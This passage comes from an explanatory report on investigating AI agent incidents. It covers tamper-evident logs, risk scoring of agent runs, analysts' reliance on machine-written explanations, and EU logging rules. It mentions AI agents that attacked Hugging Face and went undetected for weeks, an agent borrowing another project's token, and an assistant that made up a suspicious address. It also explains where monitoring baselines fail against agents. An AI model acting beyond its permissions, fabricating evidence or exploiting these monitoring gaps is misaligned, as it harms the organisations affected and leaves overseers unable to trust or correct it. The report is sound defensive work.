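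The grades would discourage investigators from naming a culprit based only on a neat timeline. But if investigators had applied them strictly to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's responsibility would have remained a hypothesis, because neither company had such witnesses in place. OpenAI's records and admission supported much more than a hypothesis. The order of the grades is also questionable, since the two companies knew who had operated the agents well before anyone could explain why the agents attacked. The grades are more useful for planning what to record than for judging existing evidence.

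Nobody has built or tested HANSARD. Sardianos and colleagues say it is still unclear when a replay is valid, how to interpret intermediate values of ρ, and whether companies could afford the system.

The proposals also disagree about whether to record the agent's reasoning and how to use it. Vispute and Kadam make stated reasons a central part of the record. HANSARD keeps them but never treats them as evidence of a cause. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out raw reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Where contracts and privacy rules allow, it seems best to keep the reasoning and clearly mark it as the agent's own account, because it can expose a false tool result, as in the July transcripts.

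### What fuller records cost

Protecting a log against alteration takes little extra storage or time, and little money on a low-fee blockchain. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain log took 272 bytes per event and the full system took 512, so 100,000 events would need about 51 megabytes instead of 27. The typical time to record an event rose from 20 to 48 millionths of a second. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity would be waiting for publication. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the low-fee price to about $23.

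The structured fields also make the records easier to search. When the researchers searched a plain log for a particular safety check, only one of the 79 matches was relevant. A search of the right field returned just that one. The researchers designed both the simulated incident and the search, so real investigations may benefit less.

Storing what the agent read and wrote takes more space. Vispute and Kadam estimate 25 to 130 kilobytes for a ten-step investigation, compared with 560 kilobytes for a system that saves the agent's whole state at every step. The estimate comes from a simplified example, and the comparison favors the smaller records because each saved state repeats everything before it. Replays could require far more resources than storage. With ten agents and 100 replays for each agent removed, HANSARD would need 1,000 replays before testing the removal of any combination of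 agents.

Private data is a harder problem, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work also contains the customer records, passwords and messages the agent handled. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key and put only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the chain. A company can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. However, the system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch.

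The same arrangement complicates deletion. If a customer asks a company to erase one event, destroying that event's key isn't enough, because the company can derive it again from the batch key. The company has to destroy the batch key too, and either lose the other events in the batch or re-encrypt their keys. The hash of the erased event stays in the chain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European privacy law. Deleting old records outright leaves a gap in the chain. Tallam suggests keeping the Merkle roots and proofs for deleted records, or disclosing the date before which nobody can check the log.

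All these systems still depend on whoever runs the recorder. An outside copy of the latest hash limits what the operator can change later, and it needn't be on a blockchain. A company that wants to reassure one customer could send that customer the hash every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one beforehand, and they did not test their system against either. A blockchain is most useful when two companies get into a dispute without having chosen anyone they both trust. Even then, the operator can delay publication, route an action around the recorder, or refuse to hand over the events. An outsider with only the published hash could show that a log had existed but not what was in it.

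## Risk scores that show their reasons

A company can protect every record of its agents' work without anyone reading those records. Security teams often use risk scores to choose which runs to examine, a method they developed for staff accounts. Software learns what each employee normally does, adds points when an account departs from that pattern, and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. The industry calls this user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), and vendors now apply it to agents.

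Exabeam, one of those vendors, publishes enough detail to follow a score from start to finish. In *A User and Entity Behavior Analytics Scoring System Explained*, Exabeam's chief data scientist, Lin (2017), rejected feeding everything into one large machine-learning model because customers needed output they could understand. Exabeam used hundreds of separate indicators instead. Experts gave each one points, and the software added up the points of all the indicators that fired in a session. Indicators that fired often got less weight, since a noisy one would otherwise inflate everybody's score.

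### From baseline to alert

The baseline is a record of what an account or machine usually does. Exabeam's *profiledFeature Analytics Rule JSON Configuration* gives an example rule that fires the first time someone creates a Windows service (a program that runs in the background) on a machine for a particular network zone. The rule trains for 14 days before it can fire. It keeps each observation for 90 days, after which the same behaviour counts as new again.

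A similar rule for the coding agent in the build example would learn which repositories the agent opens and fire when it opens a new one. With the same settings, a job that opens the billing repository once a quarter would usually look new, because most quarters are longer than 90 days. The example rule also trains on every event, so it would learn to treat anything that goes wrong in the first two weeks as normal. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in Artifactory for more than six weeks before the first security alert, long enough for such a rule to learn that behavior as normal.

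When a rule fires, the software creates a detection and gives it a rarity score based on how often that rule fires in the company. It then groups related detections into one alert. According to Exabeam's *Detection Grouping*, an alert collects detections for 24 hours from the first one. An agent that departed from its baseline once every 25 hours would therefore start a new alert each time, and the software would never add its scores together.

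Exabeam's *Risk Scores in the New-Scale Security Operations Portfolio Licenses* works through a case with three detections. The last row below applies the threshold from Exabeam's *Create Case Pre-Built Playbook*, a ready-made automation.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| add the rarity scores | 99 + 99 + 99 | 297 |
| fit the sum to a scale from 0 to 100 with an S-shaped curve | 297 becomes 38 | 38 |
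| adjust for business factors | 38 + 61 | 99 |
| compare with the threshold | 99 is at least 90 | the software opens a case |

Without the business factors, three near-maximum rarity scores would have produced a medium-priority alert and no case. Exabeam lists four attributes behind the extra 61 points: three fact-based detections scored at least 99, the most severe rule had a high severity, three detections of any kind scored at least 99, and one of the users was highly important to the business. Two of these attributes are based on the rarity of the detections, which is already included in the sum of 297, so the same three rarity scores may be counted three times.

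An analyst can see much of this by clicking "How was this calculated?". The view shows the raw sum, the score after scaling, and the business factors, with arrows for those that raised or lowered the score. The analyst can also open each detection. Exabeam's *Threat Center Detections* describes the page that opens, which shows the rule's stated reason, the original log message and the fields that the software extracted from it. A symbol marks any field whose value the software added from another source. The symbol is useful because a log entry might contain only an account name, while the claim that the account belongs to an important person comes from a table that somebody maintains by hand.

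An alert's risk score can change after an analyst has acted on it. Exabeam's *Threat Scoring* explains that the software recalculates the score whenever a detection is added to or removed from the alert. In one of Exabeam's products, restarting the analysis engine may remove obsolete detections from an open case. A company that may later have to justify closing an alert should save the score and its reasons when it closes the alert.

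### The build repair as a probability

Points rank runs, but an analyst may also want to know how likely a run is to be harmful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can give that probability if someone has estimated how often each warning sign appears in harmful and in harmless runs. A sign's **likelihood ratio** is its rate in harmful runs divided by its rate in harmless runs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

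Suppose that one in 1,000 of the company's agent runs is harmful, meaning that it does something the company would have stopped. Run 4417 shows three warning signs, with likelihood ratios of 8, 5 and 10. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

```
odds before    = 1 / 999
odds after     = (1 / 999) × 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 / 999
probability    = 400 / (400 + 999) ≈ 29%
```

| Warning sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm so far | Supporting record |
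|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0.1% | outcomes of the company's earlier runs |
| repository outside the project | 8 | 0.8% | access-log entry at 10:03:07; the project's list of repositories |
| token used from a new host | 5 | 3.8% | network address in the same entry; earlier entries for the token |
| unusual read volume | 10 | 29% | amount of data in the same entry; volumes from earlier runs |

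Unlike the ratios, the last column shows that all three signs depend on one entry in the hosting service's log. They count against run 4417 only if that run made the read. If somebody else used the token, all three contributions would disappear and the run would be back at 0.1%.

The figure of 29% also depends on independence, which is doubtful here. A run that needs a file from another project will often have to borrow that project's token and use it from its own machine, so a single cause produces both of the first two signs. The following frequencies would fit the ratios in the example:

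| Warning sign | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| repository outside the project | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| token used from a new host | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| both together | 30% | 3% | 10 |

The two signs appear together in 3% of harmless runs, ten times the 0.3% (5% of 6%) expected if they were independent, and the pair has a ratio of 10 instead of 40. Adding the read volume brings the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The log entries are the same as before, so the change in probability comes only from the assumption about how the signs are related.

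Lin writes that Exabeam designs its indicators to be as statistically independent as possible. Each Exabeam rule can also list other rules that suppress it, which is a crude way to avoid counting one cause twice. If the repository rule suppressed the token rule in this example, the combined ratio would be 80 and the probability about 7%, which is slightly too low but much closer to the correct 9% than 29% is.

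None of these figures measures motive. A run that copies the whole billing repository would trigger the same three signs whether the agent was looking for one missing file or trying to leak the code. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, says the company "does not attempt to infer intent".

### Why most alerts would be false

A detector can classify most runs correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 100 of them harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

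| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are correct. Reviewing the false ones at five minutes each would take an analyst 83 hours. For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless runs.

Overlooking the rarity of harmful cases is called the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still don't know clearly how low a false-alarm rate has to be, and that they should analyse false alerts as thoroughly as correct ones. This seems especially worthwhile for agents. If 600 of the 999 false alerts came from one habit, such as looking for missing files in neighbouring repositories,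 changing one rule or prompt could remove most of them.

Combining signals can also make detection more precise. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared behavioural detectors used alone with the same signals combined, over ten runs of its default simulated environment. On their own, the detectors raised far too many alerts. They became precise when the researchers weighted signals by rarity, added them up for each identity and passed them along the links between identities. One measure is the share of attacks found within ten false alerts a day, which suits a team with a fixed amount of time. The identities included people, devices, services and jobs, so the result may not carry over to AI agents. The recommended configuration leaves out detectors for unusual sequences of actions, although Exabeam advertises such detectors for agents.

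Customers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but they will miss more harmful runs. Splunk's *Adjust the risk threshold to avoid high alert volume* recommends basing the threshold on how likely an event is to be malicious and how much damage it could do. One of Splunk's standard alerts fires when an entity collects more than 100 points in 24 hours.

### What points and Shapley values measure

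These scales were not built to express probabilities, so a score of 99 out of 100 does not mean near certainty. Under some of its other licences, Exabeam adds up the points of all detections. A detection from a high-severity correlation rule counts for 75 points, so two of them give a score of 150, while a probability cannot exceed 100%. When an analyst creates a case by hand and gives it high priority, the software assigns it a score of 75, which only reflects the analyst's own judgement.

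Splunk's documentation for an older version of Enterprise Security describes scoring each entity relative to all the others. The software sorts the entities by their points, finds the cutoffs that divide them into fifths, and rescales each score between the nearest cutoffs. In Splunk's example, the middle three fifths of the scores lie between 47 and 57. The software recalculates the cutoffs every hour, so an agent's score can rise or fall even if the agent does nothing. This is a reasonable way to order a queue, but on a quiet day the highest-scoring entity may be harmless.

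A company could learn what its risk scores mean by checking how many past runs that scored above 90 were harmful. It would also need to check a random sample of low-scoring runs to find harmful ones that its detector missed.

Some scoring systems use models that don't simply add up the effects of their inputs, which makes it harder to say how much each input contributed. A common measure of that contribution is the **Shapley value**, from game theory. It is the average change in the output when an input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

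In the version of the build example with independent signs, the new host raises the probability by only 0.4 percentage points if it arrives first, from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it arrives last, it raises the probability by 21 points, from 7% to 29%. The average over all six possible orders is 8.3 points. The same calculation gives a very different answer if the model allows for the shared cause:

| Contribution, in percentage points | Model that assumes independence | Model that allows for the shared cause |
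|---|---|---|
| starting probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| repository outside the project | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| token used from a new host | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| unusual read volume | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| total | 28.6 | 9.1 |

Both columns correctly explain their models' outputs for the same read at 10:03:07. A Shapley value shows how a model produced its output, so it can't correct a model that counts one cause twice. It also can't show what led the agent to use the token, which still has to be investigated through the transcript and replays.

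### Baselines for agents that change

Vendors largely treat an agent as another employee. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* tells administrators to add agents to insider-risk policies just as they would add users, and warns that an agent left out could leak data without producing a risk signal. Nathalia Borges of Microsoft explained in the discussion on a Microsoft event page (Perina, 2026) that the software compares an agent's activity with indicators and behavioural baselines, then combines the signals into a risk score. Another participant asked whether any documentation explained this.

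For agents with a lasting account of their own, Exabeam says its full set of UEBA rules applies unchanged once the baseline is ready. That seems optimistic. In *Dynamic rule risk score determination in a cybersecurity monitoring system*, a patent assigned to Exabeam, Gil, Lin and colleagues (2020) note that one rule can have different false-positive rates for different users on the same network. An agent's habits can also change suddenly when its operator switches to another model, edits its prompt or gives it a new task, whereas an employee's change gradually.

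Suppose the company in the build example moves to a model that more often looks for missing files in neighbouring repositories. Harmless runs now open an outside repository 20% of the time instead of 5%, while harmful runs still do so 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. In 100,000 runs, 19,980 harmless ones would show this sign instead of 4,995, and a system using the old ratio would treat the sign as four times as strong evidence as it is. One new line in the prompt could have the same effect. A new task could make the baseline wrong in both directions, because an agent reassigned to the billing team should open the billing repository and no longer has much reason to read the web shop's.

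Starting a new baseline after each change would not work for a company that edits its prompts every week, because it would never complete the 14 days of training. Resetting can also erase a warning. In one of Exabeam's scenarios, a malicious insider changes an agent's configuration so that it sends customer data outside the company, and the software detects the departure from the old baseline. An automatic reset would have accepted the new behaviour as normal. It would be safer to store the model version, prompt and task with each baseline, and to reset only after someone other than the person who made the change has approved it. The company could also run the new version on old tasks before using it, to learn what its harmless runs look like.

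Many agents don't run long enough to establish a baseline. Exabeam acknowledges that an agent that runs for hours or days may end before its baseline is ready, so only the rules that need no history can be applied to it. *AEBA* (2026), a proposed internet standard for agent behaviour records, allows a baseline for a group of similar agents, so a new agent could start with the group's baseline. That should help if the agents in the group share a model and a kind of task.

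Exabeam's software switches off a rule that fires more than 50 times in five minutes, presumably because a person rarely triggers a sound rule that often. An AI agent could easily do so because it works faster, and the rule would then stop working during the activity it was meant to detect.

Agents also use several credentials in one run. The Exabeam white paper describes an agent that appears in one log as an API key, in another as a service account and in a third as an email address. The scoring software treats these as three entities, each with its own small total. In the build example, the run's own account and the stored token would also be separate entities. In July 2026, Exabeam was still developing both a way to link credentials to agents and checks for coding agents that open repositories outside their intended area. Opening such a repository is the first warning sign in the build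 example.

A written list of what each agent may do avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no history. SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends comparing each agent's tool calls with the tools registered for its task, and using the existing UEBA software for the rest. It concedes that most organisations don't have a detailed enough register, and suggests starting with a manual list of the agents that handle the most consequential work. Such a list would need updating when an agent's task changes, but not when its model is replaced.

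### Tests on agents

Researchers have started to test behavioural detection on agents, so far mostly with detectors they designed themselves. *TraceAegis* (2025) extracts stable units of work from an agent's past runs and checks whether new runs meet the conditions for each unit. On the researchers' own benchmark, which includes an agent that sorts patients for a clinic, it was more accurate overall than general language models such as DeepSeek-V3 judging the same runs. This result suggests that knowing an agent's usual workflow helps, but it doesn't show how the method compares with the UEBA products companies already own, or how many false alerts it would raise when harmful runs are as rare as one in 1,000.

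*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of finding agents that employees run without permission. Its evaluation pairs an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script in the same shell, with the same pattern of connections but to a different remote service. Rules based only on behaviour must flag both or neither, so they either raise a false alert or miss the agent. The paper's detector flags only the agent because it also checks whether a program connects to an address belonging to a language-model service.

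The study argues that the important question is whether the company has authorised the tool, since an agent by definition does what its user asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a clear counterexample. Comparing authorised and unauthorised activity is still a useful way to test a risk score, though. A tester could score two runs that read the billing repository in the same way, one with permission and one without. If both get the same score, the score doesn't account for the record that distinguishes them, which here is the approval.

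## How analysts use and check machine-written explanations

A risk score can bring run 4417 to the top of the queue, but an analyst still has to decide what happened and whether it matters. Analysts increasingly start from an explanation written by a language model. Researchers have studied how these explanations affect analysts' decisions mainly with conventional security alerts, such as phishing emails and suspicious commands. An analyst investigating an agent's run is in much the same position, with a plausible explanation, many underlying records and limited time.

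### Asking for evidence or for a verdict

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company whose security operations centre (SOC) monitors customers' networks for attacks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4. About 31% were about commands, typically asking what one did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

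Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. That may be right, but the conditions of use also encouraged analysts to ask for evidence rather than verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so it often lacked the information for a sound verdict. Use was voluntary and uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries. The 4% also covers only what analysts requested. GPT-4's answers about commands often inferred a purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get an opinion on whether it was an attack.

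The study, which eSentire and the Australian research agency CSIRO helped fund, has no data on accuracy. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) makes the same point about its usage figures. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts.

Practitioners elsewhere describe a similar division of work. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. Posters mostly described using the models to support decisions and rarely letting them act alone. They complained about unreliable answers and the time needed to check them.

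### When the assistant investigates first

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the Companion, an assistant the researchers built for a large university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. The Companion reads an alert, queries the logs and outside reputation services, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything in the systems it queries. The study, funded by two US government agencies, covers 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the Companion between April and July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets.

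At first the Companion reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in four weeks. They said they always attached screenshots to their own reports, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, and analysts used it on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the increase. But the screenshots are a believable explanation, because the model can falsely write that a service flagged an address but can't produce a screenshot of the result.

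A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. In one case, an alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background reading. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as if it had been found on the university's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been authentic but would have shown nothing about the computer.

Analysts reused at least part of the draft on 91% of tickets but kept the verdict on only 67% and the recommendation on 69%, so they were not simply approving whatever the Companion wrote. Whenever they changed a recommendation, they changed it to taking no action. They often had good reason. The Companion was unsure about 15 alerts for a kind of network tunnel. Analysts knew that students set up these tunnels all the time, but none of the Companion's tools could supply that fact. However, nobody independently checked the final verdicts, so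 the figures don't show whether analysts wrongly closed any real intrusions.

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. Someone reading the report a year later would find a firm verdict and no sign of doubt, which matters for an investigative narrative even when the verdict is correct.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time, based largely on the analysts' own estimates. One analyst had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion.

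### Experiments with known answers

Testing whether an explanation improves decisions requires knowing the correct answers. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation for a recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
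|---|---|---|
| confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| counterfactual: what would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The counterfactuals took more effort and gave better results. Every participant had an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the four explanation types is better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong, so it's hard to tell whether participants judged them well or just followed them. She measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust, but a high score could equally come from someone who trusts the system too much.

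In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people working alone classified 65.4% of intrusion alerts correctly, and the assistant alone classified 75% correctly. With one round of help from the assistant, people reached 86.5% and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. With repeated rounds, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%. The samples may have been small, since 65.4% and 86.5% match 34 and 45 correct decisions out of 52. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more help is always better.

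The largest gains in ordinary investigations come from a study in which the vendor of the tested product was a partner. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using Dropzone AI's product completed simulated investigations 45 to 61% faster and with 22 to 29% higher accuracy. The study had 148 analysts, according to Dropzone AI's page about it, also titled *Beyond the Hype*. It covered only escalated alerts, in which a person has to validate a malicious finding, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The study therefore provides little evidence about cases where the machine wrongly calls an attack harmless.

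### Automation bias in a phishing trial

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice with too little checking, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The concern predates language models: Rajhans cites a 2004 review by Lee and See subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". The aim was for people to rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies.

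In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested for this bias directly. Bono works for Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, without the agent. A second group of 56 saw suspicious emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The remaining 59 saw the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

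The agent had made no errors on the trial emails, so Bono planted some. For malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached reasons written for a similar harmless email. He also planted false "malicious" verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts agreeing after seeing it | Control group reaching the same verdict unaided |
|---|---|---|
| malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| malicious, false | 54% | 48% |
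| not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| not malicious, false | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The last row is more worrying, because analysts who saw a false reassurance missed the attack almost three times as often as those who saw nothing. They had reason to trust the verdict, since the experimenters had told them, accurately, that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts in the trial were correct. The same trust also reduced false alarms on the harmless emails in the third row from 35% to 14%.

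The trial can't show how much the written reasons contributed, because nobody saw a verdict without them. The order of the emails may also have affected the results. In the group with verdicts, every planted attack was among the last twenty emails, after the ones the agent had judged suspicious. The third group could have settled this, but Bono reports these error rates only for the other two.

Bono's main result is that the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no errors and closes every email it considers harmless. In Microsoft's internal tests, its precision and recall were about 80%, so about a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong and it missed about a fifth of the malicious emails. At that accuracy, the gain is about fivefold. Bono estimates that 78% of that gain comes from analysts no longer reading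 the closed emails, and 22% from the verdicts and explanations.

None of the experiments described here settles whether explanations reduce automation bias. A better test would include both false alarms and missed threats, and would give separate groups the evidence alone, the verdict alone, or the verdict with an explanation. Until then, there is little basis for the common assumption that analysts who can read a machine's explanation will catch its mistakes.

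### Three designs and what they leave to the analyst

Security agents do different parts of the work. Splunk offers an agent that investigates a finding before the analyst opens it. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a team of agents the company built for its own staff. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) presents an agent that looks for malicious activity missed by existing alerts.

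| Design | What the analyst sees | What the analyst decides | Reported evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | a recommended disposition, the reasons, the evidence, and each step on request | the final disposition; the agent changes no fields | none |
| Slack | a live view of the investigation and a report showing how agents collected and judged evidence | whether the report is right and what to do about it | one worked example, no error rates |
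| Freitas and Gharib | a new alert with a description, severity, the accounts and machines involved, and suggested remedies | whether the alert is right and how to respond | customer grades for 1,088 alerts, and tests on ten incidents |

A disposition is the label under which an analyst closes a finding, such as false positive. Splunk stresses that the analyst remains in control of the disposition. But analysts see the agent's recommendation when they open a finding, and Splunk suggests using it to "quickly close out" findings that the agent labels harmless with high confidence. People in Bono's trial checked this kind of verdict too little, so leaving the final decision to an analyst does not guarantee that it is made independently.

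Slack builds the checking into its system. One agent, the director, asks questions, and four experts answer them from different data sources. A critic then inspects the experts' claims and the tool results behind them, gives each finding a credibility score, and builds a timeline from the most credible ones. In Slack's example, an expert judged that a process handled its credentials safely. The critic found a credential exposed in a command line, and the director redirected the investigation. The final report disclosed the disagreement, which helps an analyst see where to look. However, the director receives only the condensed timeline, so a true finding that the critic scores too low could drop out early, and one successful example can't show how often that happens.

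Microsoft's agent forms several possible explanations of an incident, including harmless ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. It excludes existing alerts from that evidence so that earlier suspicions don't count as proof. It raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customers judged 80.1% of the new alerts they reviewed to be correct.

That figure is uncertain because the grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations using the agent, and customers chose which alerts to grade. The graders had also read the agent's explanation first. If they accept false alarms as readily as the analysts in the phishing trial, where about half did, the true precision is lower. In the separate test, Freitas and Gharib removed known alerts from ten complex incidents and had experts judge what the agent recovered. With a newer model, the agent's precision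 was 97%, but it found only about two thirds of the hidden activity, so a lack of further alerts doesn't mean that nothing else happened.

### Should a machine close alerts?

The strongest reason to let the machine do this work is that people already leave many alerts unexamined. Freitas and Gharib report that, by Microsoft's measurements, organisations face up to 232 incidents a day and 51% are never resolved. An attack among the unresolved incidents can do damage in the meantime. Repetitive work also wears analysts out. One of the Companion's users said it took over "the boring procedural tasks" and left more time for analysis.

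However, a machine's errors can go unnoticed. On one ticket, the Companion made up a suspicious web address that looked just like the real ones in the alert. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from, and nobody would have asked if the machine had closed the ticket itself. In an earlier experiment by Kramer and colleagues on 50 real incidents, summarised by Banstola and colleagues, fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Analysts may also lose skills they no longer practise. None of these studies measured that, but in a SOC where students were supposed to be learning the job, the same analyst who welcomed the relief from procedural tasks also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

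Bono's figures allow a rough estimate of what review would achieve. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week, 120 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails and marks the other 880 as harmless, though 24 of them are malicious.

| Treatment of the 880 emails | Attacks found, out of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent closes them | 0 | 0 | none |
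| analysts read them with the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| analysts read them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

The paper gives its reading times in seconds, but nobody could examine an email's files in two seconds, so the table's times are assumed to be in minutes. The planted attacks were emails that the agent had classified correctly. Emails that fool the agent are probably harder for people too, so 13 and 20 may be optimistic.

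Bono argues that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless, since they usually agree with it. Finding 13 of 24 attacks is a real benefit, but it takes about two hours per attack, not counting time spent on false alarms. For phishing emails, a company could reasonably decide to use its analysts' time elsewhere. The case for human review is stronger for an alert that an agent has used somebody's token to read another team's code. Such alerts should be rarer, the damage can be much greater, and the harmless explanation depends on an approval that the machine may be unable to see. Companies should therefore decide which alerts a machine may close based on both the machine's accuracy and the harm a mistake could do.

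### Testing the safeguards

One precaution is to show analysts the evidence before the machine's verdict. Singh and colleagues recommend this. Bono's control group offers some support because it caught far more of the planted attacks, but it also raised many more false alarms. Singh and colleagues note that in earlier research, delaying an AI system's answer made people rely on it less, sometimes too little. A sensible compromise would be for the analyst to record a provisional judgement, then see the machine's, and look again if the two differ, though none of these studies tested this arrangement. For run 4417, the analyst would first see the access-log entry, the command in the transcript and the token's earlier uses.

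Asking for rival explanations also looks promising. Rajhans's participants did better with counterfactuals than with plain reasons, and Microsoft's agent has to look for evidence against its own suspicions. An assistant explaining run 4417 should say what evidence would point to another holder of the token and whether it checked for that evidence. A second model can supply the opposing case, as Slack's critic does, but it may miss the same things as the first. In METR's investigation, a second AI reader was no more sceptical than the first.

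Explanations should also state what is missing, and the Companion's tickets suggest that they should name the specific gap. Analysts often deleted its general statements of uncertainty, but on 12 tickets where its tools had failed to identify a device, user or piece of data, the analysts found the information themselves. An analyst can follow up on "The hosting service's log does not identify the run" more easily than on "attribution uncertain". The filed report should state any gaps that remain.

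If a machine does close alerts, people can review a random sample of them. In the example above, a sample of 100 closed emails would contain two or three attacks on average and take about four hours to read. Reviewers as good as the control group would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Sampling would leave most of the 24 attacks undiscovered, so it is mainly useful for measuring the error rate and detecting when it rises. Reviewers should not know the machine's verdict, so the sample should also include some emails that it flagged. Since the control group also called many harmless emails malicious, someone should check the reviewers' findings before counting them as machine errors.

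Finally, analysts can record why they overrule the machine. Splunk asks for a brief reason when an analyst rates a recommendation. The university's analysts struck out 34 recommendations, and a written reason would have recorded, for the next analyst or the Companion, that student tunnels are normal there. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is easier. A company could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random share of the cases where the analyst agrees. Rajhans would log which explanations an analyst opened before acting. That log could show that an analyst never looked at the evidence, but an opened panel doesn't prove that anyone read it. A short note naming the record the analyst based the decision on would be better evidence, and another person could check it.

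## Duties to keep logs, report incidents and prove what happened

Some companies must keep logs and report serious incidents by a deadline, and court rules limit which records a judge or jury may consider. But as of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has a general law requiring a company to compile a timeline of what its AI agents did.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Most of the logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They are also meant to help the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) monitor it after sale, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

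Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention credentials, the arguments of tool calls or protection against alteration, so a log could comply and still not show whose token an agent used.

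BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance manual, wrongly applies the list's four items to every high-risk system. It also changes the third item to input that led to a search. A recruitment company that followed the manual would have to log a reference database it may not have, and might overlook the events that matter for its own system.

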